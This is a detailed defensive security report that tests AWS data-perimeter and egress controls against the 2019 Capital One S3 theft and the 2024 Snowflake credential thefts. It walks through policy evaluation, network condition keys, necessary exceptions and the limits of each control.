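# Cloud data-perimeter and egress controls tested against the Capital One and Snowflake thefts

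## How the data left Capital One and the Snowflake customers

Cloud customers protect their stored data mainly by controlling who can read what. They can also use data perimeters and egress controls. A data perimeter is a set of policies meant to ensure that only trusted identities reach trusted resources from expected networks. An egress control restricts where data leaving a network or platform can go, what route it can take, or how much can leave. Providers offer many such controls, but customers usually have to find them and switch them on. After a thief stole data from Capital One's cloud storage in 2019, Amazon responded to critics by listing services that help against that kind of attack, Krebs on Security (2019) reported.

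Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied the records of about 100 million credit card applicants from storage that the American bank Capital One kept at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Five years later, thieves used stolen passwords to export data from customers of Snowflake, a platform on which companies store and query large tables. Neither theft required breaking into the provider's own systems. Whether a particular control would have stopped either theft depends on details that short accounts leave out, especially which identity sent each request and from which network address.

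### Buckets, roles and public endpoints

Capital One kept the data in Amazon S3, a storage service that holds files in containers called buckets. A bucket sits outside the customer's private network at AWS, behind a public endpoint, an internet address where S3 answers requests from anyone with valid credentials. Each request carries a signature computed with a secret key. S3 checks the signature and the permissions of the identity behind it, then serves or refuses the request.

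Programs need credentials to use cloud services, but leaving a permanent key on a server is risky, so AWS lets customers attach a role to the server instead. A role is a cloud identity with a set of permissions. The server gets temporary credentials for the role from a service inside the cloud. These expire within hours, and the server then requests new ones. The short life limits the damage if someone steals the credentials, but S3 accepts them from any computer unless the customer has restricted where requests can come from.

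A request to cloud storage can bypass the customer's firewall entirely. The firewall filters traffic to and from the customer's own servers, but a request from a stranger's computer to S3's public endpoint never crosses the customer's network. The firewall mattered at Capital One because the credentials leaked from it.

Thompson's lawyers argued that the misconfigured servers had given her credentials automatically, and that authorization granted by mistake was still authorization. The judge rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022), because being technically able to enter a computer is different from having its owner's permission. A court could make that distinction afterwards, but S3 could check only the signature and the role's permissions, and both were valid. The U.S. Attorney's Office's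 *Superseding Indictment* (2021) made much the same point when it alleged that every copy command Thompson sent had implicitly passed for a legitimate user's command.

### The requests against Capital One

Thompson had worked as a systems engineer on S3 and had left Amazon more than two years before she began, according to Judge Forrest (2025) in *USA v. Thompson*, the appeal opinion on her sentence. She wrote a script that scanned millions of AWS addresses for misconfigured web application firewalls, which filter web requests before they reach an application. Some customers had configured theirs in a way that let outside commands reach the server and run there. *HSM and TPM Failures in Cloud* (2025), a survey of security failures in cloud cryptography, classes the method as server-side request forgery, in which an outsider induces a server to make a request on the outsider's behalf. Here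 the server requested a role's temporary credentials from the internal service that issues them, and the credentials came back to Thompson. In a statement to Krebs on Security, Amazon blamed the misconfigured firewall, "not the underlying infrastructure".

By Forrest's count, Thompson used the scan to obtain credentials from at least 200 entities and stole data from at least 30. Each set of credentials was tied to a role, and a thief could use it to read only the data that role was allowed to read.

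The best evidence on the Capital One theft is *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), the case agent's sworn statement with which the FBI opened the case on 29 July 2019. Martini drew on the bank's logs and on a file that Thompson had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The file was timestamped 21 April and held three commands. One fetched credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role" (for web application firewall). Another, which Martini calls the List Buckets command, used the role to list the names of the bank's buckets. The third, the Sync command, copied the contents of the buckets that the role had permission to read. Capital One tested all three commands and found that they worked.

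The table lists the requests as Martini describes them. IPredator sold VPN service from servers in Sweden. A VPN, or virtual private network, passes a user's traffic through its own machines, so the receiving service logs the VPN's address instead of the user's. Tor does something similar through a chain of volunteers' computers, the last of which is called the exit node.

| Date (2019) | Action | Identity | Source address |
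|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Attempt to access Capital One's data | Not stated | 46.246.35.99 (IPredator) |
| Not stated; by 22 March | Theft of the role's credentials through the misconfigured firewall | None needed; the server gave up the WAF role's credentials | Not stated for this step |
| 22 March | List Buckets, several times | WAF role | Addresses Martini believed to be Tor exit nodes |
| 22 March | Sync, "a number of times", including files of credit card applications | WAF role | 46.246.38.224 (IPredator) for "a number of" the commands; not stated for the others |
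| 21 April | List Buckets, apparently the source of the list in the GitHub file | WAF role, going by the commands in the file | 46.246.35.103 (IPredator) |

One copied file ties Thompson closely to the events of 22 March. The WAF role accessed it only once between 1 January and 20 July, on that day, and in early July an account in her name posted a question about it. Martini also mentions malicious activity from IPredator addresses on 19 April but does not describe it. Temporary credentials do not last a month, so whoever listed the buckets on 21 April, a month after the copying, must have fetched a new set, and the firewall must still have been open.

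The GitHub file listed more than 700 buckets, and the names matched real ones. That figure counts the buckets whose names the role could list, not the buckets stolen. The Sync command could copy only from those the role had permission to read, and Martini does not say how many those were.

The number of people affected is clearer than the volume of data taken. Forrest puts the number of Americans at 98 million. *Clouded Judgment*, a magazine account of the case (Cassidy, 2023), puts the total at roughly 106 million people, about 100 million of them in the United States. Most of the records held names, addresses, dates of birth and credit history from card applications. Capital One had encrypted some of the Social Security numbers or replaced them with stand-in values, but not all. The complaint listed about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. Later figures were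 slightly higher, with SiliconANGLE (2022) reporting 140,000 and 80,000, plus a million Canadian social insurance numbers. Investigators said they held between 20 and 30 terabytes, according to a news item relayed by Dissent (2019) in *Accused Capital One hacker had as much as 30 terabytes of stolen data*. That figure covered everything they held as they prepared for trial in a case with more than 30 victims, so it does not measure the Capital One theft alone.

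Capital One learned of the theft on 17 July, almost four months after the copying, when an outsider who had come across the GitHub file wrote to the bank's address for reporting security flaws. The relevant requests were in the bank's logs, and the WAF role did not normally list buckets, but nobody had acted on the unusual activity. The bank confirmed the intrusion on 19 July and called the FBI, which searched Thompson's home ten days later and seized devices holding a copy of the data, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle Tech Worker Indicted on Federal Charges for Wire Fraud* (2019). Investigators found no sign that she had sold the data or passed it on.

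### Which address S3 received the requests from

The table's most important row is incomplete because Martini attributes "a number of" the copy commands to an IPredator address and does not say where the others came from. Their origin matters because the commands could have travelled by two routes.

Thompson could have taken the role's credentials to her own computer and sent signed requests through a VPN or Tor to S3's public endpoint, where they would have arrived from the address of the VPN or the Tor exit node. Or she could have kept sending her requests through Capital One's own server, so that they reached S3 from an address belonging to Capital One. A machine that relays one outside request may well relay others, and the judge's order describes her tools as "proxy scanners", which suggests that she was looking for machines that would. A control that admits only known networks would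 block requests sent by the first route but allow those relayed through Capital One's server.

Some of Martini's wording supports the relay explanation. He describes his dated list as a record of connections "to Capital One's server", and says that the bank linked them to one person because they involved similar unusual communications through the misconfigured firewall. On a strict reading, the addresses in the table could have connected only to the firewall and never to S3.

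I think the individual entries tell against that reading.

The logs Martini describes show that someone used the WAF role to execute the List Buckets and Sync commands, and that the commands were "executed from" the Tor and IPredator addresses. Martini does not name the logs, but they look like AWS's own record of requests, which lists the address each request came from. They link a storage command, a role and an outside address, whereas a firewall's log would more naturally show web traffic.

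Prosecutors charged that on 22 March Thompson sent a command from her computer in Seattle to copy Capital One's data to a server she kept at home, and the jury convicted her of wire fraud in June 2022. The charge and conviction settle where the files ended up but not how they got there, because files relayed through Capital One's server would also have ended up on her home server.

Judge Forrest's account is more directly relevant to the route the data took. Forrest writes that Thompson saved the stolen credentials on her own computer and that they allowed her to "authenticate directly" into the customers' cloud environments, where she ran the sync command. But the account summarizes thefts from some 30 victims in an opinion about the length of Thompson's sentence, and no one had asked the appeal court to decide a question about network addresses.

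On 27 June 2019, just after an acquaintance in a chat channel begged her not to go to jail, Thompson wrote that she was "ipredator > tor > s3" on all of it. Martini took this to be her method. The chain runs from the IPredator VPN through Tor to S3 and includes no Capital One server. Taken literally, it doesn't quite match the logs, because some of the copying came from IPredator. If Tor had always been the last hop, S3 would have received every request from a Tor exit node. Thompson was boasting about several victims at once, and was probably listing her tools more than describing a fixed order.

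A reconstruction published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, starts from the other assumption. Its author built a small test environment and worked from a command shell on the compromised server towards the private bucket. He acknowledges that the exercise involved "a fair amount of speculation". It shows that such a route is feasible, but it is not evidence that Thompson took it.

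The trial testimony that reached the press does not include a source address. Cassidy reports Martini's account of an interview in which Thompson first said she did not recall downloading any data, then admitted she had. He also reports an AWS manager's explanation of why the responsibility lay with Capital One, and describes how an FBI computer scientist found the stolen files on Thompson's home machine in a folder named "aws_dumps".

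The direct route is therefore much more likely for the requests whose addresses Martini lists. The remaining copy commands probably took it too, since the same person was using the same role on the same day.

### The Snowflake customers

Snowflake sells its platform as a service on the internet. Each customer's account has its own web address, and unless the customer restricts access, anyone with a valid username and password can log in from anywhere. The 2024 thieves therefore did not need a misconfigured server. They could reach the data through the platform's login page, as the Capital One thief had through S3's public endpoint in 2019.

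The main technical account of the Snowflake thefts comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which published *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion* in June 2024. UNC5537 is Mandiant's label for the thieves. Mandiant found no evidence that they got in by breaching Snowflake's own systems, and it traced every incident it worked on to stolen customer credentials.

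Most of the passwords came from infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved logins from an infected computer and send them to criminals, who trade them in bulk. Some of the infections dated back to 2020. In several cases the infected machine belonged to a contractor who also used it for games and pirated software. Mandiant identified three things the affected accounts had in common. They did not have multi-factor authentication, so a password was enough to log in. Their passwords were still valid, in some cases years after the theft. They also had no network allowlist, a setting that lets a Snowflake customer limit logins to known addresses.

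Once inside, the thieves first used their own tool to list the account's users, roles and other details, and ordinary database software to run queries. To take large tables, they copied query results into a stage, a file area where Snowflake holds data on its way in or out, compressed the files there, and downloaded them to machines they controlled. According to Mandiant, they mostly connected through commercial VPN services, including Mullvad and Private Internet Access, and used rented servers, some from a Moldovan hosting company, to take the data out.

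The earliest access Mandiant found was on 14 April 2024. By the time Mandiant published its report, it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organizations. Mandiant described these as potentially exposed, so the figure is not a count of confirmed thefts.

Individual cases give a better idea of how much data was taken. AT&T told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 that thieves had copied files from its workspace on a cloud platform between 14 and 25 April. The files held records of nearly all its mobile customers' calls and texts over about six months of 2022, but not their contents. A seller claimed to hold 1.3 terabytes of data on 560 million Ticketmaster customers. This claim is unreliable because it comes from a criminal advertising stolen data.

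The Snowflake evidence on source addresses is clearer than Capital One's but less detailed. Mandiant describes no relay through a customer's own server, so there is little doubt about the route. The logins came from VPNs and rented machines outside the customers' networks. But Mandiant pooled its findings from many victims, and its report does not list for each customer which address sent which query on which day.

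Federal prosecutors in Seattle, in the district that tried Thompson, have charged a Canadian, Connor Moucka, and an American, John Binns, over the Snowflake thefts. Moucka's trial was listed for 19 October 2026, and witnesses in the case may testify about the logs. Until then, Mandiant's report remains the account to test controls against.

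## What a data perimeter is, and when a control would have stopped a theft

The requests that copied data out of Capital One's buckets and the Snowflake accounts carried valid credentials, so a control could have blocked them only by checking something other than whether the credentials were valid. Amazon's data perimeter is an organized way of adding such checks. The idea comes from company data centres, where, according to AWS (2025), a trusted network and strong authentication formed a boundary that kept untrusted parties out and data in. A bucket behind a public endpoint has no such boundary until the customer defines one in policies.

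### Three conditions and six objectives

AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines a data perimeter using three terms. Trusted identities are the roles and users in the customer's own AWS accounts, plus AWS services acting for the customer. Trusted resources are the buckets and other resources owned by those accounts or by AWS services acting for the customer. Expected networks are the customer's data centres and virtual private clouds (VPCs, private networks inside AWS), plus the networks AWS services use when acting for the customer.

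AWS's *Perimeter overview* gives the rule as a formula:

access in the perimeter ⇒ trusted identity ∧ trusted resource ∧ expected network

A request must meet all three conditions to get through, but it can still fail if the identity lacks ordinary permission to read the file. A perimeter can therefore restrict access but never grant it. It also doesn't settle which of a company's own roles should be able to read which of its own buckets. Capital One made that choice badly, letting a role meant for a firewall read credit card applications.

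Each condition yields two objectives. For instance, the customer wants to stop outsiders from reading its buckets and from using its network to reach AWS. AWS recommends a type of policy for each objective. A service control policy (SCP) sets the maximum permissions for identities in the customer's AWS organization. A resource control policy (RCP) sets the maximum permissions anyone can have on the organization's resources. A VPC endpoint policy governs requests that pass through a VPC endpoint, a private connection from a VPC to an AWS service.

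The table's last column shows how each objective applies to one recorded request, a Sync command that someone ran with Capital One's WAF role from an IPredator address on 22 March 2019.

| Condition | Objective | Policy type | Applied on | The Sync request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Only trusted identities can access my resources | RCP | Resources | Satisfied: the role was the bank's own |
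| Identity | Only trusted identities are allowed from my network | VPC endpoint policy | Network | Does not arise: the request came from outside |
| Resource | My identities can access only trusted resources | SCP | Identities | Satisfied: the buckets were the bank's own |
| Resource | Only trusted resources can be accessed from my network | VPC endpoint policy | Network | Does not arise |
| Network | My identities can access resources only from expected networks | SCP | Identities | Violated |
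| Network | My resources can only be accessed from expected networks | RCP | Resources | Violated |

Only the two network objectives distinguish the thief's requests from the bank's own traffic. She had the WAF role's credentials, so AWS treated her as a trusted identity, and the files she requested were in a trusted resource. Capital One could have fully met the other four objectives and still lost the same data.

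AWS recommends the network conditions for risks that include stolen credentials. In its example, a developer mistakenly e-mails credentials taken from a server, and an outsider uses them. VPNs and Tor made Thompson harder to trace, but they help little against an allowlist, which refuses every address that is not on it.

The table shows the policy types AWS currently recommends. AWS (2022), a slide deck, has the same table with resource-based policies in place of RCPs. A resource-based policy attaches to a single resource, such as a bucket. AWS added RCPs to its overview of data perimeters only on 13 November 2024. In 2019, a customer could therefore have pursued an objective with one kind of policy but not another, so claims about the theft need to specify the policy as well as the objective.

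### Access, egress and detection

The network conditions are a form of access control that admits or refuses a request based on where it comes from. An egress control checks where data is going, by what route, or in what quantity. Detection only raises an alert after something has happened, and a person or a program then has to act on it.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, took action against Capital One over its move to the cloud. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) listed failings in network security controls, data loss prevention and the handling of alerts. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order supports the general diagnosis of weak controls, but it doesn't identify a particular missing policy or show which control would have refused Thompson's requests.

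Egress control usually means filtering outgoing traffic at the edge of a network that the organization runs. For example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised this kind of control after the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020, in which attackers hid malware in an update to Orion, a widely used network-management program. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* recommended opening fewer ports to outgoing traffic and letting fewer systems reach the internet directly.

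If Thompson sent the Sync request directly to S3, as the evidence suggests, S3 returned the file straight to the IPredator address and the bank's outbound filters had no traffic to inspect. S3 would have refused the request if a network condition had been in place.

S3 returns a file to whoever requested it, so limiting where requests can come from also limits where the data can go first, but not where it can go next. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* describes a laptop that reads data over the company network and stores it, then joins a public Wi-Fi network and uploads the data to a personal bucket. The read passes the network test, and the upload travels over a network the company does not control. Customers try to close this gap with always-on VPN software and monitoring programs on the laptop, though AWS concedes that neither is foolproof.

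The resource conditions come closest to an egress control because they limit destinations. AWS uses them to check that the resource an identity is trying to reach belongs to the customer's organization, so they could stop a role from writing files into a bucket in a thief's own AWS account. They would not have stopped Thompson, who copied the files to a server at home and whose requests named only the bank's buckets. The condition keys that AWS lists for data perimeters (the facts about a request that a policy can test) also don't measure volume. A role with permission to read a million files can read them all through requests that each satisfy the policy, so a limit on quantity has to come from another control.

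AWS defines a data perimeter as a set of preventive controls, so detection is not part of it. An alert's value depends on how quickly someone responds and whether the response can undo the harm. For instance, AWS suggests a rule that detects when someone starts forwarding logs to an outside account and runs a program to remove the forwarding. Forwarding continues until someone stops it, so even a late response saves most of the logs. But a response can't undo the theft of a file that has already been copied. Martini dates all the copying he describes to 22 March, so an alert could have saved the data only if it had led someone to cut off the role that day. A slower response would still have been useful, because the same weakness was open a month later.

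### Five questions to ask of a control

Anyone who claims that a particular control would have stopped a particular theft should be able to answer these questions:

1. Did the control exist on the date of the request?
2. Did it cover the identity that sent the request, or the resource that the request asked for?
3. Would its condition have come out as "deny" for the request as the logs recorded it?
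4. Would an exception that customers normally make have let the request through?
5. What would the thief have needed to do next?

The tests in this report assume that the customer had turned the control on and configured it in the usual way. For a detection tool, the test is whether it would have raised an alert, not whether it would have denied the request.

Dates matter because AWS updates its guidance in place. A reader who looks up the network perimeter today finds a recommendation to use resource control policies (RCPs) and may not notice that the recommendation postdates both thefts.

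Coverage often fails because applying a control across a whole company tends to break things. AWS services frequently use a customer's roles from AWS's own networks, and a network rule on every identity would interrupt them. AWS therefore advises customers to tag the identities most open to misuse and apply the identity-side rule only to those. The rule doesn't cover a role without the tag. AWS's examples of high risk include credentials that a developer can take from a server and use from another network. Capital One's WAF role was also attached to a server, so a customer following this advice should have tagged it, provided someone recognized that the firewall could leak credentials.

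We can tell whether the condition would have denied a request only if we know the fact it tests. The recorded addresses have gaps, so the answer is firm for some of the Capital One copy commands and inferred for the others. For Snowflake, the answer holds for the usual case but not for every customer.

The exceptions to a perimeter rule matter as much as the rule. AWS's sample policy for buckets lets through AWS services acting for the customer, partner companies connecting through their own VPC endpoints, and any role that carries an exemption tag. IPredator was not a Capital One partner, but if somebody had given the WAF role the exemption tag to get an application working, the sample policy would have accepted the role's requests from any address. Some of the stolen Snowflake passwords came from contractors' machines, and a company whose contractors work from home has a reason to keep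 its allowlist wide or exempt them from it.

The last question separates blocking a particular request from preventing the theft, which people tend to confuse. If S3 had refused Thompson's requests from IPredator, she could have tried to relay them through Capital One's own server, the route used in the Cloud Security Alliance's reconstruction. Capital One could therefore still have lost the data to a second attempt, even if a network condition had blocked every request in the logs. Thompson had credentials from some 200 organizations, so she might instead have given up on Capital One, which would then have kept its data only because easier targets were available.

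Occasionally there is evidence of what happened where a control was in place. Senator Ron Wyden asked CISA whether firewalls that blocked outgoing connections could have neutralized the SolarWinds malware. In a June 2021 letter, the agency's acting director, Brandon Wales, agreed that blocking all outgoing connections would have done so. CISA had observed victims' networks where such a firewall stopped the malware's connection attempts and no further intrusion followed. These cases are better evidence than a thought experiment, although the attackers may have had no interest in some of those networks anyway. Wales added that the measure does not work against every type of intrusion and, as quoted in The Hill's *Cyber agency says SolarWinds hack could have been deterred*, "may not be feasible given operational requirements for some agencies". His first caveat applies to Capital One, where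 the copying itself needed no outgoing connection from the bank's network, and his second raises the question of exceptions again.

### The objection from hindsight

A sceptic can object that this exercise is too easy, because once the thief's route is known, somebody can always find a setting that would have closed it. Fiebig (2019) compares computer security with aviation safety in *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*. He grants that in hindsight "everything can be considered preventable", but counts an incident as preventable only if established best practice would have averted it or greatly reduced the damage.

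Fiebig classes a 2011 attack on the security company RSA as not preventable. Intruders got in through a flaw for which no fix existed, after a clerk opened an infected attachment, and used what they stole to breach the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. The clerk could have left the attachment alone, but reading mail from outside was the clerk's job. Fiebig classes the theft of 143 million people's records from the credit agency Equifax as preventable, because Equifax had not installed a patch that was already available. The attack on the shipping company Maersk falls in between. Maersk could hardly have kept out malware that arrived in an update to its tax software, but dividing its network by country would have confined the damage to Ukraine.

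The date question serves the same purpose as Fiebig's test but is somewhat stricter, because it depends on whether a particular feature was available on a particular day. It rules out the worst kind of hindsight, in which a critic faults a company for not using something that nobody could yet buy. The exception question deals with another kind. A critic who knows the attacker's route can always imagine a rule with no gaps, but a working company has to let in partners, contractors and automated services. Fiebig does not ask about exceptions. His judgement on Maersk assumes that the company could have divided its network and carried on shipping, which is plausible, but he does not show it.

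The objection still holds in part, because a control may pass all five questions and yet have been one of many that a company could have chosen, with no sign beforehand that it would matter. Fiebig himself points out that a company that spends money on security and has no incident can't tell whether the money or luck was responsible. AWS tells customers to choose perimeter controls based on a threat analysis, which is sensible, but helps only if the analysis would have included a leaking firewall.

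The best evidence of what Capital One could have foreseen comes from its regulator, the OCC. It found that the bank had not set up effective risk assessment before it began moving to the cloud in about 2015, that its internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses, and that its board had failed to act effectively on some of the concerns the auditors did raise. The OCC made these findings after the theft, so they may also reflect hindsight. The auditors' concerns are harder to dismiss if they predate the theft, but the OCC's order does not give their dates or subjects.

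## Bucket policies that admit only known networks

In 2019, AWS had no resource control policies, so a customer that wanted to block requests from unexpected networks had to attach an access rule, called a bucket policy, to each bucket. Whether such a rule would have blocked Thompson depends on how AWS combines it with the other policies that apply to the request, and on what the rule can test.

### How AWS decides a request

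AWS refuses every request by default, except those from the root user, the login that owns the account. Any other request needs at least one policy that allows it, and a denial in any applicable policy overrides all the policies that allow it (AWS, 2025). AWS checks for denials first.

If the role and the bucket belong to the same account, S3 needs only one allow, either in the role's own permissions or in the bucket policy. A bucket policy that allows reads from known addresses without denying others therefore doesn't stop a thief who has stolen credentials for a role with read permission. If Capital One had written such a policy for the bank's own addresses, Thompson's read from a VPN would not have matched it, but S3 would still have served the file if the WAF role's own permissions allowed the read. To block her, the policy would have had to deny reads from all other addresses.

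### What the network keys contain

A policy can test three main facts about where a request came from. One is the public address from which the request arrived, held in the key aws:SourceIp. For a server inside AWS, this is the server's own public address, according to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*. AWS Community's *Can we use aws:SourceVpc condition without a VPC endpoint* says that the service reads this address when the request arrives, whereas some other facts, such as whether the user passed multi-factor authentication, are stored in the credentials. A thief who uses stolen credentials on another computer therefore changes the address that the policy tests.

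The other two keys describe private connections. AWS defines aws:SourceVpc as the VPC whose endpoint carried the request, and aws:SourceVpce as the endpoint itself. Both keys are present only when the request uses a VPC endpoint, in which case aws:SourceIp is absent. A server inside a VPC that the policy lists can still send requests with no aws:SourceVpc value if its traffic takes the public route.

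Every request therefore lacks either an address key or a VPC key. When the key is missing, a test for whether its value is on a list returns false, and a negated test, for whether the value is off the list, returns true. Customers can add "IfExists" to the name of either kind of test to make it return true whenever the key is missing.

In a policy that denies requests from unlisted networks, the network tests are negated, so adding "IfExists" doesn't change their results, though AWS recommends it to make the intention clear. "IfExists" does matter for yes-or-no tests. Anonymous requests, for instance, have no value for the key that identifies AWS services, so a test for "not an AWS service" comes out false, and the denial does not apply to them, unless the test includes "IfExists".

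The address test and the VPC test also need to be in the same statement. AWS's *Conditions with multiple context keys or values* gives the rule that conditions within a statement combine by AND, so the denial takes effect only if all of them are true:

deny ⇔ address not listed ∧ VPC not listed ∧ no exception applies

In these deny statements, a missing value counts as not listed, so a customer who puts the IP address and VPC tests in separate statements locks everybody out. A request through a VPC endpoint has no source IP address value, so the address statement denies it. A request from the office has no VPC value, so the VPC statement denies it.

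### One policy and three requests

*Building a data perimeter in AWS* (Yatskevich, 2022) includes a bucket policy with all these parts. It denies everyone every S3 action on one bucket and its files if five conditions are all true. The table shows how the conditions apply to a read request that the WAF role sends by each of three routes.

| Condition in the policy | From a VPN or Tor address | Relayed through the bank's server and a permitted VPC endpoint | Relayed through the bank's server over the public internet |
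|---|---|---|---|
| aws:SourceIp is not in the listed range | True | True (key absent) | True, unless the range includes the server's public address |
| aws:SourceVpc is not the listed VPC | True (key absent) | **False** | True (key absent) |
| The caller is not an AWS service | True | True | True |
| No AWS service is making the call with the role's credentials | True | True | True |
| The caller is not a service-linked role, which an AWS service creates for its own use | True | True | True |
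| Outcome | Denied | Not denied | Denied, unless the range includes the server's address |

S3 denies the read from the VPN because the request comes from outside the bank's networks. This denial overrides the role's permission to read the file.

The read through the permitted endpoint does not meet one of the denial's conditions, so the denial does not apply. S3 then checks the other policies, which allow the role to read the file, and serves it. An outsider in Seattle composed the request, but the policy does not block it because it came from the bank's server through the bank's endpoint.

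The third route depends on the customer's list of addresses. If the bank's applications normally reached S3 over the public internet, the bank would have had to list their addresses, and those entries would also have covered requests that a thief relayed through one of those servers. If the applications normally used endpoints, the bank could have left the public addresses out. Even then, some traffic may take the public route by accident. AWS warns that an S3 endpoint carries only requests for buckets in its own region (one of the geographic areas into which AWS divides its service). A server that reads a bucket in another region may therefore bypass the endpoint.

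Thompson could also have rented a server from AWS and sent her requests through her own VPC endpoint. The aws:SourceVpc key would then have held the identifier of her VPC, which the bank would not have listed. This defence can fail if the customer uses a wildcard instead of an exact identifier, because the wildcard may also match other customers' VPCs. AWS says there is no valid use for wildcards in these keys.

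### Would the policy have stopped the copying?

The case for this control can be set out as an argument:

1. On 22 March 2019, a bucket policy could deny reads by source network.
2. The copy requests reached S3 from outside the bank's networks.
3. Every bucket from which Thompson copied card applications had such a policy.
4. No exception in the policy covered the WAF role's requests.
5. Therefore, S3 would have refused the copy requests.

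The first premise is true. The aws:SourceIp key dates from the early years of AWS's policy language, and AWS introduced the two VPC keys when it launched VPC endpoints for S3 in 2015. The keys that exempt AWS services are harder to date. Security Boulevard's *AWS Condition Context Keys for Reducing Risk* (2021) explains them. It was written after Scott Piper, a cloud security specialist, complained on 4 May 2021 that the overlapping keys were "chaos". The service keys therefore existed by that date, but this does not show that Capital One could have used them two years earlier.

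Each exception in Yatskevich's policy narrows the denial, so S3 would still have refused Thompson's read from a VPN if the bank had written a policy with only the address and VPC conditions. Without the newer condition keys, though, the bank would have had more trouble keeping its own systems working.

The second premise is well supported for the copy commands that Martini traced to an IPredator address, because Capital One would have had no reason to list that address as a known network. The premise probably holds for the other copy commands too.

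The third premise is the most open to doubt. The bank had more than 700 buckets, and a bucket policy protects only the bucket it is attached to. If the bank had protected its most important buckets first, it would presumably have started with those holding Social Security numbers, provided it knew which ones they were. The OCC's criticism of its risk assessment gives some reason to doubt that it did. The WAF role might also have been able to read the card applications if an analyst had exported them to a second bucket with no policy.

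The fourth premise holds for Yatskevich's policy. The WAF role belonged to the bank and was in use on a server, so it was neither an AWS service nor a service-linked role, and Thompson sent her requests directly to S3. Exceptions that a customer adds are less predictable. Rackspace's *Capital One data breach* (2019) notes that a firewall might have a legitimate reason to use S3, such as storing its logs, so somebody might have exempted the role. An exemption on the log bucket alone would have been harmless, but one copied into every bucket's policy from a common template would have allowed Thompson's requests.

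If the bank had put such a deny policy on the right buckets, S3 would have refused the copy requests that Martini traced to IPredator, and very probably the others. The control was available, and it did not depend on anyone noticing that the firewall leaked credentials.

### The exceptions a network rule needs

A simple list of networks does not cover every way a company's data moves. For example, some AWS services act under their own identity. One of them, CloudTrail, records requests made in an account and writes its logs to a bucket from AWS's network, so a network rule would block them. AWS does not let customers exempt a service with NotPrincipal, the policy element that applies a statement to everyone except the identities it names, but they can now use the aws:PrincipalIsAWSService key. Without that key, a customer could have left log buckets out of the rule or limited the denial to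 reading and listing files. Limiting the denial would still have stopped Thompson while letting CloudTrail write its logs.

Other services use the customer's credentials. Athena, for example, runs queries on files in S3 and reads the bucket on behalf of whoever submitted the query. A policy can now exempt such calls with the aws:ViaAWSService key. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about what happens without it. Its description of the network keys implies that an address condition still lets these calls through, while *IAM JSON policy elements* warns that the target receives the calling service's address instead of the user's. Customers can find out which is correct only by testing.

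Replication needs an exception too. When S3 automatically copies new files from one bucket to another, it uses a role from the customer's account, but the requests come from AWS's network. AWS recommends putting an exemption tag on the role. An outsider can put the same tag on a role in another account, so AWS tells customers to combine the exemption with a rule that admits only their own identities. Customers still have to write and maintain these exemptions. Partners also need exceptions because they connect from networks that the customer does not own. In 2019, a bank could have listed a partner's addresses or endpoints and updated the list whenever the partner changed them.

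A missing exception can cause failures outside the bucket the administrator had in mind. AWS gives an example from its key management service, in which a customer denies the use of an encryption key from any address not on a list. When EC2, the service that runs rented servers, requests the key to decrypt a disk, the key service denies the request because it comes from an unlisted address. This disables the customer's own server.

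The policy can also lock out the person who wrote it. Yatskevich's version denies every S3 action, including changes to the bucket policy, so a thief with a powerful role cannot remove the rule from outside. But if an administrator mistypes the bank's address range, S3 will refuse attempts to correct it from the office. AWS advises customers to analyse their existing traffic and test these policies thoroughly before using them in production.

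### Covering more than 700 buckets

Restricting one bucket to known networks is a modest task, but to do it for 700, the bank would have had to find out which networks used each bucket and which exceptions each one required. A bucket of web logs, a bucket that receives copies from another region and a bucket shared with a credit bureau all need different policies. A script can install the same policy on every bucket, but a person has to determine whether an unfamiliar address in last month's traffic belongs to a partner or an attacker.

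The lists need upkeep because, in the approach AWS describes, a customer names its address ranges, VPCs and endpoints individually. When a team opens a new VPC, somebody has to add it to the policy of every bucket the team uses. The lists are likely to become looser over time, because a missing entry breaks an application and its owners complain within minutes, while an entry that admits too much causes no trouble until a thief uses it.

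Two features that Capital One did not have in 2019 have reduced this work. In August 2025, AWS updated its guidance to include aws:VpceOrgID, a key that recognizes any VPC endpoint in the customer's organization, so for S3 the customer no longer has to list each VPC. Customers can also apply one rule to every bucket from a central account.

### What Thompson could have done next

Even a policy on every bucket would not have hidden the names of Capital One's buckets. AWS treats the List Buckets command as a separate action, s3:ListAllMyBuckets, which does not apply to any particular bucket, so no bucket's policy governs it. The similarly named s3:ListBucket lists the files inside one bucket, and a bucket policy can deny it. To block the account-wide list, Capital One would have had to restrict the role.

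Thompson could have tried every bucket on the list. The Sync command would have failed on the protected buckets but worked on any readable one that the bank had missed, so she could still have taken any data with a copy in such a bucket.

She might also have used an AWS service to read the files. If the WAF role had permission to use Athena, she could have submitted a query from her VPN. Athena would then have read the bucket with the role's credentials, and the policy's exemption for such calls would have allowed the read. A policy without that exemption might have blocked the read, but it might also have broken the bank's legitimate queries. Nothing in the public record suggests that the WAF role could use Athena.

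Relaying the reads through the compromised server was the more obvious option, and later condition keys do not prevent it, though they make stolen credentials harder to use elsewhere. The key aws:Ec2InstanceSourceVpc identifies the VPC to which AWS delivered a server's role credentials. A policy can compare it with aws:SourceVpc and deny the request if they differ, without a list of networks. Cyware's *AWS Introduces Global Condition Context Keys to Improve EC2 Security* (2023) reported the key's introduction on 21 March, almost four years after Thompson copied the data. Such a policy would have denied her requests from IPredator. If she had relayed them through the server and an endpoint in its VPC, the two values would have matched. A companion key ties the credentials to the server's private address, but a request relayed through the server would match that too.

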